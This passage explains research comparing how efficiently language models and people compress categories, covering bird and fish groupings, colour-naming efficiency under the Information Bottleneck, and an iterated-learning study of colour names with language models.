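|---|---|---|---|
| People: robin and penguin, trout and salmon | 1.00 | 1.25 | 2.25 |
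| k-means: robin, everything else | 0.81 | 0.50 | 1.31 |

The k-means grouping scores best because k-means is designed to minimize the spread in this model's encodings. People might encode the two birds close together, in which case their grouping would score better. The total adds bits to squared distances, so doubling all the positions would quadruple the spread without changing the bits.

Across 13 models, $\mathcal L$ also had no significant correlation with scores on a broad test of knowledge ($r=-0.20$). Shani and colleagues take this as a sign that compression and ability are different things, but the result could also mean that $\mathcal L$ misses what makes categories useful. They describe their measures as one lens among many and acknowledge that judgements of this kind may not capture the full complexity of human concepts.

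Human categories look more efficient in research on colour words. In *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018) measured the trade-off between how complex a language's colour vocabulary is and how accurately it conveys colours. Vocabularies across languages were close to the best possible. Languages differed mainly in how they balanced complexity and accuracy, much as learners with different values of $\beta$ keep different amounts of detail. So people's categories can look inefficient by one measure and nearly optimal by another, at least when the concepts also differ.

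Imel and Zaslavsky (2025), in *Evolution and compression in LLMs*, applied the colour measure to language models. They used iterated learning with artificial colour names, which the models learned from examples in their input. The names were random at first but became more efficient over the rounds, as they do with people. However, only Gemini 2.0, the model best at learning from examples in its input, reproduced the wide range of compromises found in human languages. The other models settled on simple vocabularies.

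This partly supports the claim that language models compress more than people do, but it doesn't imply that people are inefficient. A model with a simple vocabulary gives one name to colours that many people would distinguish. But all these models had already been trained on a great deal of human writing about colour, so the experiment cannot separate a bias toward simple categories from what they had learned from that text.
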